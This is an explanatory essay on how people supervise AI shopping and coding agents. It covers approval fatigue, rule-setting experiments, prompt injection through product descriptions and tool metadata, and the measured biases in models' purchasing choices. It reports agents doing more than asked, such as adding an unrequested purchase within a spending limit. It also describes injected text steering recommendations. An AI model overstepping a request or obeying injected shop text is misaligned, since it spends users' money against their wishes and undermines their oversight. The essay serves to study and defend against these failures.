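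#### Experiments on approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a language model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

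The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer or shopper usually has. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In August it made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

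Yan tested 113 people in the United States who don't work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked |
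|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% |

People who set rules did worst because they mostly avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. For the lounge pass, 61% of those asked said yes, compared with 32% of the people who decided on every action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt already protected by them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so that feeling is poor evidence of actual control.

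No real money was at stake, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomisation. The gap between that group and the group helped by a model wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did work when people committed to them, and "never" blocked 31 actions without another question. A firm $50 cap in a Walmart account is more like "never" than "ask", at least if the customer turns down requests above the cap.

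#### Asking less often, about the right thing

Prompts also fail when they don't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by asking permission to run "update_checkout" instead of saying that the total will rise to $54.52.

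People do pay attention to some requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan gives people a choice they can understand, and it comes up less often. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen is closer to a plan because it appears once per purchase and shows the item and the total. Someone who buys groceries through an agent every day might still start approving without reading.

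More approval screens won't help if an agent misunderstands the job. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. For example, an agent asked to buy a kettle, with permission to spend $50, could buy a $44 kettle and a $6 box of tea.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," in which an operator gets less practice as a machine takes over more of the job, and so is less prepared to step in. Their remedies include pauses that make people think before approving. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from professional work, where skill matters more than in buying a kettle. But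 a person who hasn't compared kettles for five years may not know that $44 is a high price for one.

### What shoppers say they would allow

Most people say they want to check a purchase before an agent completes it. Digiday reports that in a 2026 survey by Okta, which sells software for managing logins, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent buy something without their review, including 41% who wouldn't allow it at all. Another 31% said they were likely to allow it, as did 62% of early adopters of the technology.

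Survey answers about shopping agents depend heavily on the question. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within set limits if they made the payment themselves, but only 9% would let an agent shop autonomously and complete the purchase. In the same survey, 31% said a successful low-risk purchase, such as reordering household staples, would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided they had safeguards such as an instant override.

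Consumers may also be growing less willing to let agents buy for them. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, found in late 2025 that seven in ten consumers were at least somewhat comfortable with agents making purchases. In its next quarterly survey, 55% were not comfortable, according to HomePage News. Differences in the samples or the wording may explain part of such a large change in a few months, and Riskified sells protection against the risks it asks about.

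These surveys record how people expect to behave, and the experiments give reason to doubt those expectations. Many of the 67% in Okta's survey would presumably be happy with an approval button, but Anthropic's testers had one and approved most of the dangerous commands.

### What the agent reads and the person doesn't

A person can review a purchase carefully and still miss why an agent chose it, because agents read text that people rarely see, including MCP tool descriptions, Agent Cards and llms.txt files. Prompt injection takes advantage of this. A language model receives its user's request and a shop's text as one sequence of tokens, so it can mistake a sentence in a product description for an instruction and recommend the product because of it.

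Yan points out that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe what the tools do. The protocols mostly offer ways to limit the damage:

- MCP tells clients not to trust a tool's labels unless they trust the server.
- A2A's signatures reveal whether someone has altered an Agent Card.
- AP2 keeps language models away from the approval screen and checks the final order with ordinary code.
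- Payment tokens can restrict a charge to one shop and one amount.

None of these measures stops a shop from writing a manipulative description of its kettle. If a prompt injection makes the agent recommend the $44 model and the person approves the purchase, the signature, mandate and token will all be valid.

Agent makers try to catch injected instructions. Claude Code scans outside content for likely injections and warns the model about them, then checks the model's actions against the user's request. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with these defences on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The test used the same outside browser connection for both companies, so it left out safeguards built into their own browser products,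 and OpenAI has since updated its review mode. Even a very low success rate for attacks is a problem for shoppers, because they usually can't tell when one has succeeded.

### How agents choose between products

An agent can also choose badly when nobody is attacking it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop showing eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical person. Over hundreds of trials per product category, they randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

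They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product *j* has a score *U* and the chance that the agent picks it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

The sum covers all eight products. Each product's score adds up the effects of position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for that product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.060 to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^1.060, or about 2.9. A kettle with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, its odds become 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

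These are the estimated chances for a product that starts at 10%:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also strongly affected which products the models chose. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's position could suddenly become better or worse.

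These effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a machine interface, a ranked list of product data. The models were still more likely to choose products in certain positions, usually near the top, and products labelled "Overall Pick". Telling them to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label. A shopper who would be happy with a cheap kettle therefore has reason to tell the agent so.

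The researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

The researchers tested models from 2025 in a mock shop without detailed product pages. They didn't test people, who also tend to favor items at the top of a list. But people differ in what they choose, and millions of customers may use the same model. A seller with the description or position that model favors could then win most of their purchases at once.

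### Adverts that no person sees

Shops have long charged sellers for human attention. Amazon earned $20 billion from advertising and $68.5 billion from online store sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Enders Analysis in Digiday. An agent that searches Amazon's products on a person's behalf threatens the advertising income even if the person still buys from Amazon.

TechSpot's *Walmart prepares for a future where AI agents do the shopping* quotes Hari Vasudev, Walmart's US technology chief, as saying in 2025 that "advertising will have to evolve". In the same article, a Gartner analyst expects that agents won't spend long on emotional images. A photograph of a steaming kettle on a winter morning may help sell the kettle to a person but give an agent almost no information. The seller has more to gain from a precise description, a better rating and a good place in the results.

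Shops can still sell sponsored places in the top row. Allouah and colleagues estimate that the "Sponsored" label lowers a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.135, while moving to the top row raises it by 1.224, so paying for a sponsored place there would be well worth it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label lowers the score by 0.263 and the top row raises it by only 0.344, so the label cancels most of the benefit.

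The shopper could end up worse informed than before. On a web page, they see "Sponsored" next to the kettle and can take it into account. In a tool's results, the label would be one field among many, and the shop might leave it out or the agent might not mention it. A shop's own endorsement could be even more valuable. By the same estimates, an "Overall Pick" label would let a seller nearly double its price without selling less to agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4. If shops started selling that label, their customers would be paying for advertising they never saw.

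Shoppers already seem suspicious of shopping agents. In a survey by the advertising company Horizon Media, reported by Chain Store Age, 76% said the agents should work for them, but only 27% believed they do.

### Who holds the controls

The agent's provider has the most influence over an ordinary purchase. It chooses the model, decides when the agent asks for approval and writes the summary the person reads. It can also change the defaults for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with automatic review.

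The retailer decides whether an agent may enter, what data it gets and which products come first. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) names Delta, United Airlines and Amazon among the companies that ban purchases by agents. A customer who is willing to let an agent book a flight can't overrule the airline. Browser makers have less power over an agent that uses an outside server, but they decide whether people can see which WebMCP tools a page offers.

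Card networks can refuse a payment and help decide who bears a loss. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes an agreement between the two companies under which users would eventually be able to set spending caps, restrict purchases to certain merchants and require approvals. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, which reverse disputed card payments. According to Fortune (2026), Visa will ask much the same questions in a dispute as it does now: whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly.

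People own their money and accounts, and can usually revoke an agent's access to them. For more limited control, they depend on settings that companies design. Someone shopping for a kettle can ask the agent to list every one it rejected, but has no independent way to check that the list is complete.

### When a sale needs no human reader

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much broader argument about the loss of control. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. This dependence gives people influence even over institutions that weren't designed to treat them well.

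AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments without a sudden takeover. If competition pushes these institutions to use AI for more of their work, they have less need to keep people satisfied. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the law.

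A shop's website is a small example of the same dependence. It has to be clear enough for a person to find a kettle, understand the delivery terms and pay. If most orders came from agents, a shop could neglect those pages and lose few sales. People who wanted to shop for themselves would then get worse service, which would give them another reason to use an agent. Some W3C reviewers worry that WebMCP could lead sites to neglect the pages people use.

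The best reply is that shops still need people to want kettles and pay for them. People set the goal, own the account and can revoke the agent's access. If an agent keeps choosing kettles with bad lids, its user can return them and switch to another agent. Agents may strengthen the customer's position by comparing 50 shops and reading terms and conditions that almost nobody reads. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a future in which AI replaces people throughout the economy. An agent that spends a person's wages on that person's instructions is still far from that.

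These replies are convincing for shopping today, when agents complete well under 1% of purchases and nearly every shop still has a website for people. But the replies depend on people being able to notice a bad result and go elsewhere. A customer who removes an agent from a Walmart account can open the website and buy the kettle without it. Someone whose tax office had closed its web pages for people would have the same right to revoke an agent's access, but would then have no way to file online.
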